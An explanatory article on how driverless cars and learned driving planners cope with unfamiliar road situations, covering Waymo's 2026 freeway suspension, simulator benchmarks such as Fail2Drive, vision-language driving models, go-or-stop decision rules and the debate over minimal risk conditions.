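A closure like this has no cones, no signs and no fixed location. The planner should treat the patrol car as a moving barrier across every lane and both shoulders. If it treats the patrol car as just another slow vehicle, the shoulder will count as a free path around it. The driverless car could recognise the manoeuvre from the flashing lights and repeated side-to-side movement together, since a patrol car on its way to an emergency has no reason to zigzag. The June software improved the response to emergency vehicles only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, and a traffic break on an otherwise open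 freeway may not have met that condition.

California's DMV banned driverless Waymos from the state's freeways on 11 November and made the order public on 17 November. Its spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, told KQED that the cars' repeated entries into active work zones were an "imminent hazard to public safety". He said the latest incidents happened after the restrictions and corrective measures that followed the incidents of 18 May. Waymo then also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other freeway markets, which Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* lists as Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

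On 19 November, Waymo filed recall 26E086 over how its cars respond to closed freeway lanes, and another recall over how they respond to officers' hand signals. Each covers 4,488 vehicles that use the fifth or sixth generation of its driving system. Waymo attributes the freeway-lane defect to unusual circumstances and says that none of the eleven incidents caused a collision or injury. It also says that its cars have 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers.

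The crash comparison covers Waymo's driving in general, so it is weak evidence of the risk inside a work zone. Eleven entries without a collision are also too few to be very reassuring. Even if each entry independently had a 24% chance of causing a collision, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in eleven. Infobae reports that road workers' associations are also concerned about driverless cars, because workers often rely on eye contact with a driver to know that the driver has seen them.

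CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that, to get the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The company told CBS News that it would keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* says the loss of freeways could change the routes, length and cost of rides in California. On 30 November, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy, so its driverless service was still off freeways at the start of December.

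## Reasoning about situations absent from training

A car that drives between cones into a closed freeway lane makes an error by doing what works on almost every other stretch of freeway. Learned planners are prone to this kind of error because they copy recorded driving, which includes very few closed lanes or dark signals. Researchers are trying to fix this with explicit rules, models that describe the scene in words, slower planners that take over in unusual scenes, and training on simulated rare events.

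### Why imitation repeats ordinary driving

Imitation learning trains a model on recordings of human drivers. The recordings pair the sensor readings at each moment with the driver's next action, and training adjusts the model until its output is close to that action on average. Developers often assume that the road will resemble the recordings. Hodge and colleagues call this the closed-world assumption.

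Most recorded driving consists of following a lane. A model can therefore do well in training by following the lane unless a familiar cue points to something else. An illustrative calculation shows what happens when the cue is unfamiliar. Suppose drivers stopped in 2% of the recorded moments and kept going in the other 98%, so the starting odds of stopping are 2/98, or about 0.02. Each cue in the scene multiplies these odds:

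odds of stopping = 0.02 × strength of the cue

The back of a stopped truck appears thousands of times in the recordings and might multiply the odds of stopping by 1,000, raising the probability to about 95%. A wall of hay bales never appears in them. If it looks only slightly like things that drivers stopped for, it might multiply the odds by 5, raising the probability to only about 9%, so the car keeps going even if its cameras and lidar detect the bales clearly.

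A model can also learn the wrong cue. If every roadworks site in the recordings has a warning sign, the model can learn to change lanes when it detects the sign and ignore the barrier behind it. The car will then change lanes at sites with a sign, but not at a site where the crew has not put one up.

Human drivers usually correct a drift early, so recordings of their driving rarely show a car that is already too close to a barrier. A model trained on these recordings can drift a little and end up in a position for which it has no examples.

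### The paired routes of Fail2Drive

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measured how much worse learned planners drive when a scene departs from their training. It used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that responds to what the car does. Earlier CARLA tests often reused scenarios from training, so a high score could come from memorisation.

Fail2Drive has 100 pairs of short routes. The routes in each pair have the same location, road layout and traffic. One contains a standard CARLA event, and the other changes one thing about that event, such as replacing a pedestrian with an animal or parking a car at an odd angle. Any difference in score between the two should come from that change.

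The table gives a combined score out of 100. It is the harmonic mean of a driving score, which drops for collisions and traffic violations, and the percentage of routes completed successfully. The first seven planners are learned models, and the last is a set of hand-written rules.

| Planner | Input | Familiar routes | Altered routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 30.3 | 27.5 | 9.1% |
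| UniAD | Six cameras | 41.2 | 33.9 | 17.6% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.5 | 48.5 | 7.7% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 72.4 | 61.5 | 15.1% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 80.9 | 62.2 | 23.1% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 80.8 | 67.5 | 16.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions | 86.4 | 64.8 | 25.0% |
| PDMLite-F2D (rules) | Exact object positions | 96.3 | 94.6 | 1.7% |

The success rates of all seven learned models fell on the altered routes, by 22.8% on average. Orion and TCP had the smallest drops, but their success rates were lower to begin with.

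Among the four best-performing learned models, Gerstenecker and colleagues found the largest drop, 53.6% on average, in scenes that required an unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. The models usually kept following the lane instead of stopping or waiting. In one case, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle across the road and still planned to drive at full speed. PlanT 2.0 had the largest drop of any model on blocked roads, 69.5%. The simulator gave it the exact position of every object, so better sensors would not have helped.

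When a wall blocked the road, all four models' scores fell from about 100 to zero. Four of the five walls carried a full-size picture of a road, which could fool a camera. But TransFuser++ also had lidar, which measures a flat surface whatever is printed on it.

Other tests showed which cues the models had learned. TransFuser++ scored 33.15 at a construction site and zero once the researchers removed the main warning sign. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 with traffic cones and zero without them, although the large construction warning was still there. It also swerved around a mailbox that was on the centre line but not in its way, probably because a cone would normally be there.

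The models' performance dropped less, by an average of 7.2%, when they only had to slow down or stop for something that looked unfamiliar. Some of what they had learned about pedestrians carried over, since they were more likely to respond correctly to deer and zebras, whose upright legs look a little like a person's, than to pigs and crocodiles.

These are research models tested in a simulator that is only roughly realistic, and Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that the scores would transfer to real roads.

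### Writing the missing knowledge as rules

An explicit rule doesn't need thousands of recorded examples, and the vehicle code already supplies one for dark signals.

Rules can also help with perception. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes rules that use the behaviour of other vehicles to correct a misread traffic light. A learned model labelled what each nearby vehicle was doing, such as turning left or going straight through the intersection. The software then looked for groups of at least two vehicles that did the same thing at nearly the same place within 20 seconds. If a group was crossing in front of the car, or the front vehicle in the car's lane had stopped, the rules classified the light as red and overrode the detector.

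The tests used eight CARLA recordings from four simulated towns, with 100 or 200 other vehicles. Accuracy rose in all eight. The largest gain was from 25.73% to 81.29%, and the smallest was from 35.15% to 40.59%. The original detector left more errors to correct than a better one would. It only had to decide whether a red light applied to the car, and it was right less than half the time in five of the recordings.

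In another test, the rules ran only when the detector was especially uncertain, which saves computing time. When the researchers added noise to the detector, the rules raised its accuracy from 61–79% to 83–96%, depending on the town.

Kimbrell and colleagues present this as a method for malfunctioning signals, but they tested it on misread lights, not dark ones. At a dark intersection, the same rules could make the car wait too long, because cross traffic keeps moving as drivers take turns and the car could keep inferring a red light. The software would need a third possible answer for a dark signal. The method also relies on observing other traffic, so it would not work on an empty street.

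The same study inferred hidden obstacles from groups of vehicles changing lanes. It reports 100% accuracy for stopped vehicles, but every recorded frame contained both an obstruction and a group lane change, so false alarms were impossible. Animals were a harder test because the detector had not been trained on them and missed them all. With the rules added, the system found 29% of these cases in one town and 33% in another.

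### Describing the scene in words

Nobody can write a rule for every event. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and can describe or reason about a scene in words, might handle some events that no rule covers, because it has learned from far more than driving. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ball rolling into the street. A model with general knowledge can infer that a child may follow, so the car can slow down before any child is visible.

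In a typical design, the model receives camera images, describes what matters in them and proposes an action such as "stop" or "move left". A planner then turns the action into a path. A vision-language-action model also produces the path itself.

General knowledge doesn't make a model a good driver, though. In one of the case studies in *SteerVLA* (2026), an off-the-shelf model roughly described a construction site but struggled to choose the immediate action. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that its model chose the correct combination of steering and speed in 17.77% of test scenes before training on driving examples and in 70.73% afterward.

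Better training examples can help. In *AnchorReasoning*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) labelled 416,119 frames of rare driving situations. The labels link the important objects in each scene to the reason for an action, and that reason to a path. Training on these examples improved the planned paths of the eight models they tested and cut computing time by an average of 0.32 seconds per frame, because the models wrote less text.

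*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model built by the chip company NVIDIA. The model takes in images from several cameras and the car's recent motion. It generates a short explanation that links something in the scene to a decision, and a second network uses this to generate the car's path for about the next six seconds. NVIDIA reports that planning was up to 12% more accurate on difficult cases than in a version that produced only a path. In simulation, the model left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. The company also reports that the delay in road tests was 99 milliseconds and that further training made the model's explanations 37% more consistent with its actions.

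### Whether the words control the car

Those are the company's own figures. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) reports independent tests of two of NVIDIA's released models and two others. The researchers kept the images the same and changed the model's written reasoning, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". If the reasoning determines the path, the path should change too. As a control, they reworded the text without changing its meaning.

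With Alpamayo-1.5, the newer NVIDIA model, reversing or otherwise altering the decision moved the path an average of 0.64 metres more than harmlessly rewording it did. That is about a fifth of the change caused by blanking the cameras. With Orion, altering the decision had no more effect than rewording it.

When Alpamayo-1.5's unedited reasoning specified left or right, the path ended on that side in 71 of 155 scenes. For Alpamayo-R1, it did so in 59 of 121. Both rates are slightly worse than chance. For AutoVLA, a model from outside NVIDIA, the path matched the reasoning in 187 of 202 scenes on one data set and 66 of 74 on another.

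The comparison is a bit crude because it depends on where the path ends. A car that nudges left on a road bending right could still end up on the right. AutoVLA also receives driving instructions, so its text and path might agree because both follow them. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the text explains the path. According to Manalu and colleagues, NVIDIA's released R1 model lacks the reinforcement learning behind its 37% figure. Alpamayo-1.5 has had such training and did no better.

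When the researchers edited an object out of the images, the models stopped mentioning it, but the path they generated sometimes barely changed. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, gives one possible explanation. Some designs generate the text and the path from the same visual features without making the path depend on the text, so the text may only justify the path after the fact. An engineer who finds "stopping for a dark signal" in a car's log therefore can't assume that the signal made the car stop.

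Models can also describe things that aren't there. In one Fail2Drive scenario, a group of pedestrians walked along the car's lane. SimLingo, which can describe the road in words, often described following a nonexistent car or cyclist. It collided in 87% of these scenes, and its score fell from 98.50 to 19.68. Following a vehicle is common in its training, so it seems to have reused the familiar description.

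*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about cause and effect in real driving scenes. At a green light, for example, the light affects what the car does now, a pedestrian at the kerb could affect it in a moment, and a van parked on the shoulder doesn't matter. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Driving models scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower than the general-purpose models they were built on. Driving training may therefore erode some of the general knowledge that made a vision-language model attractive.

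Models that answered more questions correctly weren't reliably better at changing their path when the researchers changed the scene. The reference paths for that comparison came from software and a language model, so they are less certain than recordings of real drivers.

### Switching to a slower planner

Written reasoning takes time, and most driving doesn't need it. A two-part system uses a fast learned planner for ordinary scenes and switches to a slower one that writes out its reasoning when a scene looks difficult. How well this works depends largely on the switch, because the slower planner can't help if the system mistakes a difficult scene for an ordinary one.

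Yang and colleagues' switch is a small network that scores the complexity of the camera image before the model generates text. If the score is below 0.7, the model chooses an action directly. Otherwise, it first fills in a fixed form covering the conditions, the important objects, the available lanes and its intention. During training, rules checked that the form and the action were consistent. For example, a red light required a stop, and a pedestrian in the car's path required slowing or stopping.

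This training raised rule consistency, the share of complex test scenes in which the form and action obeyed the rules, from 62.15% to 97.20%. A high score is to be expected, since training had rewarded the model for passing the same rules. The researchers then tested the model on six sets of unusual scenes, about 100 in each, including night driving, construction zones and bad weather. Rule consistency fell to 85.18%, and the share of correct actions fell from 80.14% to 65.47%.

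The switch also got worse, sending 25.10% of the complex unusual scenes to the fast planner, compared with 6.65% in the standard test. It missed 38.62% of the scenes that depended on traffic signs, partly because signs are often small and near the edge of the image. A dark signal is also small and easy to overlook.

Rule consistency between a model's description of the road and its action doesn't show that the description is true. If the model labels a closed lane as open and then drives into it, the action is still consistent with the description.

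The delay averaged 430 milliseconds when the system switched between planners and 520 when it used the slow planner for every scene. A car travelling at 13 metres a second covers almost 7 metres in 520 milliseconds. Using the slow planner for every scene also reduced the share of correct actions to 77.87%. In one simple scene, the slow planner detected a risk that did not exist, and the car slowed unnecessarily.

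Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, base the switch on danger instead of complexity. TransFuser++ proposes a path, and the software adds up the risk at each point along it. Each nearby road user contributes:

risk = A · e^(−d²/2)

Here d is the distance from the road user, measured in standard deviations of its risk zone, and A is the peak risk. For an ordinary car A is 3, so the risk exceeds the threshold of 0.7 when a path comes within about 1.7 standard deviations. A slower planner then calculates a less risky path. The software also adds risk for crossing certain lane lines or entering an intersection without right of way.

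In 160 simulations, a car or an ambulance drove through a red light. TransFuser++ alone hit the other vehicle in 48 of them. With the slower planner available, that number fell by 89%, to 5. But in seven other simulations the slower planner swerved to avoid the vehicle and hit a tree or a fence, so total crashes fell by 75%, to 12. TFv6, a newer learned planner, had 8 crashes without a second planner. The two-part system also ran slower than real time and used exact speeds and lane positions from the simulator, so the test gives little indication of how it would perform in a real car.

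*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) introduced AESOP, a system designed to account for the time a language model takes to respond. A fast detector flags anything unusual, and the language model then assesses whether it matters. Until the answer arrives, the controller keeps the fallback options available. In tests, a small drone slowed and descended while the language model was running, then either continued or landed. A comparison method that ignored the delay sometimes received its answer after the available landing options had changed.

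*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) presents FORTRESS, which does more of the reasoning in advance. During normal operation, its models identify safe places to go and ways the plan could fail. If a monitor detects a problem, a fast planner builds a path to one of those places that avoids areas the models identify as unsafe. A car could similarly keep track of the nearest shoulder or side street, although it has fewer options than a drone and usually has traffic behind it.

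### A dark signal in a two-part system

Suppose a car is 60 metres from an intersection, travelling at 13 metres a second, and a power cut has put out the signals. The fast planner has learned to stop for red lights. It detects an empty lane and no red light, so it proposes to keep going.

The switch must reject that proposal. If it scores only the camera image, it might not detect anything unusual, because most of the street looks normal. The mismatch between the map and the unlit signal can trigger the slower planner directly.

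The car needs about 34 metres to stop gently, which leaves 26 metres, or two seconds, for the slower planner to respond. A delay of half a second is fine. If the planner takes three seconds, the car has only 21 metres left and has to brake at about 4 metres per second squared. Following AESOP and starting to slow at once would be better. If the signal turns out to be green and hidden behind a truck, the car has lost only a little time.

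The slower planner might then report an unlit signal, dark street lamps and drivers taking turns. It would propose stopping and waiting its turn, which is correct in California. However, neither two-part system's published rules mention a dark signal.

Janssen and colleagues' rules give the car right of way by default. The car loses it at a red light, or at an intersection without traffic lights if someone is coming from the right. An intersection with dark signals has traffic lights, but none of them is red, so the rules, read literally, give the car right of way unless an emergency vehicle is approaching.

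The rules of Yang and colleagues could also teach the car the wrong action. They require a stop for a red light or a stop sign, and penalise an unexplained stop when the lane is free and no signal applies. Training could therefore penalise a car for correctly stopping at an empty intersection with dark signals. If the model marks the scene as uncertain, the rules forbid the car to accelerate but don't require it to stop.

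Neither group designed its rules for a power cut, but a rule for dark signals would be easy to add. The car could then handle this scene without written reasoning, as long as it recognised the outage. The slower planner would be more useful for tasks that are harder to write rules for, such as working out whether a person in a plain jacket is directing traffic.

The slower planner should also stay in control until the car has crossed the intersection. If the switch chose a planner separately for each camera frame, the fast planner could take over again at the stop line, detect no red light and go out of turn.

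### Training on simulated rare events

A company can simulate power cuts instead of waiting for hundreds of real ones to collect examples. Engineers can switch off the signals at a simulated intersection and vary the time of day, the traffic and the number of drivers who fail to stop. A rule-based driving program then demonstrates the correct response, and the learned model trains on those demonstrations.

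Gerstenecker and colleagues released tools for building scenes absent from training. The tools include 17 animated animals, altered stop signs and large walls that block the road. Users can change one feature at a time and run the rule-based driver first to check that a scene has a solution.

Adding rare events to the training set isn't enough if the model learns only that stops are common. In the earlier hay-bale example, raising the share of stops in training from 2% to 20% would raise the starting odds of a stop from 0.02 to 0.25. The model would then assign a 56% probability to stopping for the bales, but it would assign the same probability for a harmless mailbox that looked equally unfamiliar. The training set also needs scenes where the car should drive past strange objects, such as cones in the next lane.

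The Fail2Drive models had learned some patterns specific to their simulator, including the standard layout of its construction sites. A model trained on simulated power cuts might likewise learn one artist's version of an unlit lamp and fail to recognise a real one when it reflects light at dusk.

Demonstrations can also teach a learned model the wrong cues. A rule-based driver that provides them using exact information may brake for a van that the car's cameras can't yet detect. The model then has to copy an action with no visible cause, and may learn to brake in response to some irrelevant feature of the scene.

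Fail2Drive can't show whether training on its new scenes would help, because its rules reserve them for testing. A more convincing experiment would be to train a model on simulated dark signals, then test it on recordings of real ones and of intersections where a working signal was hidden.

### Larger models or more rules

The main argument for improving learned models is that nobody can list every event. Yu and colleagues argue that hand-written systems become brittle as the rules and exceptions multiply. The strongest evidence here is that TFv6 crashed in 8 of the red-light simulations and TransFuser++ in 48, with no added rules in either case. NVIDIA also reports steady improvement as it enlarged its model from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that Poutine, a model that reasons in words, won a 2025 competition that Waymo ran on difficult driving scenes.

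This evidence is less direct than it looks because developers often include red-light runners in their training data, as Janssen and colleagues note. TFv6 may just have learned a known event better. On Fail2Drive, the learned models that scored highest on familiar routes did much worse when the scene changed. SimLingo's score fell by 23.1% despite its vision-language training.

The best evidence for rules is in the last two rows of the Fail2Drive table. PlanT 2.0 and the rule-based driver both had exact information from the simulator, yet PlanT 2.0 lost 25.0% and the rule-based driver 1.7%. The comparison isn't fair, because Gerstenecker and colleagues extended the rules to cover the new scenes but kept those scenes out of the learned models' training. The result still shows that rules can work very well once somebody has thought of the event and the car has the right information.

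Existing rules cover dark signals and closed ramps, so it makes little sense to rely on a model to work out the correct response from general knowledge. Learned models are more useful for recognising the signal, the cones or the officer, and for handling combinations of events that no rule covers.

A set of rules will still have gaps, so its default matters. If the default in Janssen and colleagues' rules were to yield, a car with no rule for dark signals would probably wait too long at the line. If the default were to assume right of way, the car could enter the intersection without stopping.

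## Deciding whether to continue, slow down or stop

A car that is unsure whether it has right of way can yield, go, slow down, take another street, pull over or stop where it is. The best choice depends on what the car can still detect and how dangerous it would be to stop there.

### Five possible responses

The table lists the responses from least to most disruptive. The figures are for a car travelling at 13 metres per second on a city street and braking gently, at 2.5 metres per second squared.

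| Response | What the car must detect | Road and time it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Its lane, who has right of way, and a clear path | Nothing extra |
| Continue slowly | The same, but over a shorter distance | 29 metres and 3 seconds to slow to 5 metres a second |
| Reroute | An open turn onto a road inside its operational design domain | A usable side street, and often several minutes |
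| Pull over | A free space at the kerb or on the shoulder, and any cyclist in between | A gap longer than the car, and at least 34 metres in which to stop |
| Stop in the lane | The lane ahead and the traffic behind | 34 metres and 5 seconds |

Stopping in the lane requires the least sensing, so it is often the only response left when part of the car has failed. Pulling over can be harder than continuing because the car has to find a gap and check the space beside it. A car with a blinded side camera might be able to drive straight ahead but not move safely to the kerb.

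A car can reroute only if it detects the problem early. A car that detects a dark signal from 100 metres away may still be able to turn into a side street, but one already at the stop line with a queue behind it has to cross or wait.

A more disruptive response isn't necessarily a safer one. On a freshly paved street, for example, continuing slowly is usually better than stopping.

### Where a stop is most dangerous

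On a quiet side street, a stopped car is mostly a nuisance. A driver approaching from behind at about 47 km/h needs about 34 metres to react and brake hard, assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared. On a freeway at 100 km/h, the same driver needs about 106 metres, and a collision at full speed has more than four times the energy. Freeway drivers also don't expect a stationary car ahead.

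The main danger to a car in an intersection is being hit from the side, where its doors protect people less well than its bonnet or boot. A car that stops there can also block every approach. At the dark crossroads in the earlier example, which handled 1,800 cars an hour, it could hold up 30 cars a minute, and one of them might be an ambulance. A car that may need help should therefore stop before it enters the intersection, where it does much less harm than it would 10 metres further on.

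The right response depends on the fault as well as the place. Connected Automated Driving's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in a European glossary, gives two examples. A car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might move to the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might halt immediately.

### Weighing a wrong crossing against a wait

A simple rule compares the cost of going wrongly with the cost of waiting. The car should go if:

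p × C < W

The car should cross only if p, the probability that crossing is wrong, is no higher than W/C, where W is the loss from waiting and C is the loss from a wrong crossing.

Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points for a wrong crossing and 1 point for a one-minute wait. The car should then go only if its chance of being wrong is below 0.1%. If the wait would last ten minutes and block a bus, the penalty for waiting might be 200 points, which raises the limit to 20%. In the earlier camera example, a missing light left a 50% chance that the signal was working, which is above both limits. News of a regional outage cut that chance to about 0.01%, which is below both.

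A limit of 0.2 is less risky than it sounds, because a wrong crossing here means only that the car enters when it should have waited, and most wrong crossings end without a collision. If one in 100 led to a crash and the penalty for a crash were 100,000 points, the average penalty for a wrong crossing would be the 1,000 points used above.

The car has to estimate how long the whole wait will last. Suppose p is 0.01, so going has an expected cost of 10. A car that considers only the next minute compares 10 with 1 and waits. If nothing changes and it still counts the next minute as costing 1, even though later minutes cost more, it waits again. After ten minutes it has incurred a cost of 200 to avoid a cost of 10. Waiting makes sense if something useful is likely to happen, such as a truck moving out of the way.

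Slowing down also changes the calculation, because a collision at half the speed has a quarter of the energy. If the harm fell in proportion, from 1,000 to 250, the limit for a one-minute wait would rise to 0.004. That assumption is reasonable for a car creeping towards a possible barrier but poor in an intersection, where the cross traffic's speed causes most of the damage and a slow car spends longer in the way. At 2 metres a second, a 25-metre crossing takes more than 12 seconds.

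### What the rule leaves out

Legal duties don't fit well into a sum of costs. California law requires a stop at a dark signal even if the street is empty, and an officer's order to wait applies however long the queue gets. A planner should rule out unlawful actions first and then use costs to choose among the rest.

The probability p is an estimate, and a small probability is hard to check. To be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 0.001, a company would need about 3,000 comparable crossings without an error. Few companies will have that many recordings of dark signals in heavy rain.

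The rule also treats each car separately, although the cars in a fleet share the same software. If 500 cars each went ahead with a 0.2 chance of error, 100 would be wrong on average. But if they misread the situation for the same reason, nearly all could be wrong on the same evening. Setting a maximum p for going ahead, however harmful it is to wait, would limit the damage.

In practice, it is mostly the manufacturer that decides how much weight to give each possible bad outcome. In the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to define their own acceptance criteria for risk. They must take into account accident data, the performance of competent and careful human drivers, and the state of the technology, where such information exists. The approval authorities or their technical services then assess the result.

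The regulation limits those choices. The system must give the highest priority to protecting human life, and it may not prioritize its passengers' lives over those of people outside the car. It must also adapt to traffic "in an appropriate safety oriented way", for example by avoiding disruption to the flow. These requirements don't determine whether the penalty for blocking a bus for ten minutes should be 20 points or 200. Raising it from 20 to 200 would move the limit from 0.02 to 0.2.

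A company has incentives to get that number wrong. It faces lawsuits and recalls after a crash but loses little when 40 people on a bus are delayed, so it may make its cars too ready to wait. If it is competing on journey times, it may make them too reluctant to wait. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are effectively subsidising automated vehicles. He also describes local officials as often among the best informed and least empowered people in the field. These officials could supply the missing figures, since a city's transport department can estimate the cost of a blocked bus lane better than a software company can.

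### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's recall report states that the car detected water that might be impassable and "proceeded at reduced speed". The flood washed the car into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026), but nobody was hurt.

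Continuing slowly does little to protect a car in deep water, even though it looks like a sensible compromise between driving on and stopping. A car floats when it displaces its own weight in water. If it weighs 2,200 kilograms and has an underside of 8 square metres, water about 28 centimetres above the underside will lift it, ignoring any that leaks in, and this depth doesn't depend on the car's speed. The tyres lose grip before the car floats, because the water is already carrying part of its weight.

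Slowing down can also give the car time to learn more, but muddy water hides the road, so the car may know little more about the depth from 10 metres away than it did from 50. It might estimate the depth better by comparing the edge of the water with the road heights on its map.

Under the decision rule, stopping is the better choice here. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the water is too deep, and driving into deep water carries a penalty of 10,000 points. The expected penalty for continuing is then 1,000 points, and slowing down barely reduces it. Suppose also that stopping short of the water carries a 2% chance of a rear-end crash, with a penalty of 5,000 points, and that the delay adds another 50. The expected penalty for stopping is then 150 points. This stop is also less likely to surprise drivers behind than one on a clear road, because the same water is in front of them. At 40 miles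 an hour, the car needs about 64 metres to stop gently, so it has to detect the water from at least that far away.

Waymo restricted its service the same day. Its Safety Board decided on 24 April to conduct a recall, and the company filed the report on 6 May. The interim remedy used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This makes a car less likely to encounter a flooded road, but it doesn't appear to change how the car responds to one, so a car that met an unexpected flood on a permitted road might still slow down and drive in. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall, and the agency asked for an amended report describing it.

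### Does a stop in the traffic lane count?

If the San Antonio car had stopped in its lane before the water, the stop could have counted as reaching a minimal risk condition. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021), the standard that defines the levels of automation, notes under its definition of the term that a Level 4 or 5 system may stop the vehicle within its current travel path. The system may also perform a more extensive maneuver, such as leaving the traffic lanes or returning to a depot. What it does depends on the failure, the operational design domain and the conditions at the time.

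In a 2022 post for Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, Smith argues that this definition needs a minimum standard because it is otherwise circular. If the minimal risk condition is whatever stopped state a system can reach in its present circumstances, any system that reliably stops will always reach it. Reaching it without human help is what separates Level 4 from Level 3, so a system that can only stop in its lane would qualify as Level 4. Yet the classic Level 3 system is one that stops the car if the human doesn't take over, without consistently moving it to the shoulder.

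He splits the term into an attainable condition and an expected condition. The attainable condition is the best the car can do given the limits of the automated driving system, the rest of the vehicle and the road. The expected condition leaves out the limits of the automated driving system, so a badly designed system has to meet the same standard as a good one. At a minimum, the car should stop outside any active traffic lane unless the vehicle or the road prevents it.

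Three of Smith's examples show the difference. A car whose driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic may be physically unable to reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane satisfies both definitions. The same is true if a blizzard makes a narrow road impassable for everyone. But if a collision with a deer destroys the sensors the car needs to find a clear path to the shoulder, stopping in the lane may be the best it can do and still fall short of what Smith expects, because the driving system has failed. He wants people to call this a failure, though he doesn't think every such failure deserves blame.

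After the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Smith applied the argument to remote assistance. He would classify a car as Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for help. He thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label if the car simply pauses in live traffic in a way a human driver would not.

That label would have serious consequences for a robotaxi, which has no fallback-ready user on board. A remote assistant who only gives advice is not a substitute for one.

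There seems to be no published reply to Smith, but J3016 suggests one. It describes itself as "descriptive and informative rather than normative" and sets no performance requirements. It also assigns levels by how a car is designed, not by how it performs when something goes wrong. On that view, a robotaxi that freezes is a Level 4 car that has failed, and regulators should deal with the failure without changing the label. Smith partly agrees, since he accepts that a failure doesn't prove a car was misclassified. The reply is weaker if engineers designed the car to pause in the lane until somebody answers, because the pause is then part of the design.

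J3016 is also inconsistent on this point. Its explanation of fallback describes Level 3 systems that can reach a minimal risk condition when there is a clear shoulder beside the car but not when there is no shoulder. This implies that stopping in the lane doesn't count as a minimal risk condition, at least for those systems, but the note on Levels 4 and 5 says that it can.

Smith concedes that it is hard in practice to decide where the driving system ends and the rest of the vehicle begins. He asks whether a brake actuator belongs to the driving system, and whether the answer changes if an ordinary car would have the same part. His floor would be hardest to apply to vehicles built for automation from the start, because their parts are closely integrated.

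A minimum standard for how a car stops also wouldn't settle whether it should have stopped. At a dark signal, the road is passable and the trip can usually continue. The best response is often for the car to take its turn and cross, in which case pulling over to the kerb is unnecessary, however well the car does it.

The April 2021 edition of J3016 appears to be the latest. Smith reports that "minimal risk condition" may soon become "mitigated risk condition", a change he considers unfortunate. The new term would fit the loose definition better, since almost any stop mitigates some risk, but it would also be harder to interpret as requiring a minimum level of safety.

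### What international rules require

A minimal risk manoeuvre is the action that brings a car to a minimal risk condition. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) classifies these manoeuvres and gives basic principles for choosing one to suit the situation. The paper *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* also calls for a hierarchy of stopped conditions for different kinds of failure. But this first part of the ISO standard has detailed requirements and tests for only the two simplest types of manoeuvre, a straight stop and a stop within the lane, so a car could pass the tests without being able to reach a shoulder.

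The European regulation is stricter about location. In the 2022 text, which the Commission has since amended, the car must stop "in the safest possible place", taking into account the traffic and the road. It should aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared unless it has a severe failure, and it must signal to passengers and other road users that it intends to stop. Smith's problem arises again with the word "possible", because the regulation doesn't make clear whether a car with poor sensors may take its own limitations into account when judging which place is safest.

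Under the regulation, a car that has stopped in a minimal risk manoeuvre may also move again only after its self-checks or a human operator confirm that the cause of the stop has gone. If its designers treated a dark signal as a reason for the manoeuvre, the car could be stuck until the power came back. A car designed to handle dark signals as part of normal driving could proceed when its turn came.

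Missing lane markings could cause similar trouble. They are among the conditions the system must recognise as part of its operational design domain, and the manufacturer sets the limits of that domain. If a manufacturer required visible markings everywhere, the car would have to stop on a repaved street that had not yet been repainted. A remote operator could then ask it to move to a better place nearby, but only at up to 6 km/h. At that speed, the car would take 15 seconds to clear a 25-metre intersection.

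In June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum approved two closely matching texts on automated driving. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that countries must write the first, a global technical regulation, into their own laws, while the second, UN Regulation No. 185, provides for countries to recognise one another's approvals. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers will need audited safety management systems and must keep monitoring their cars in service.

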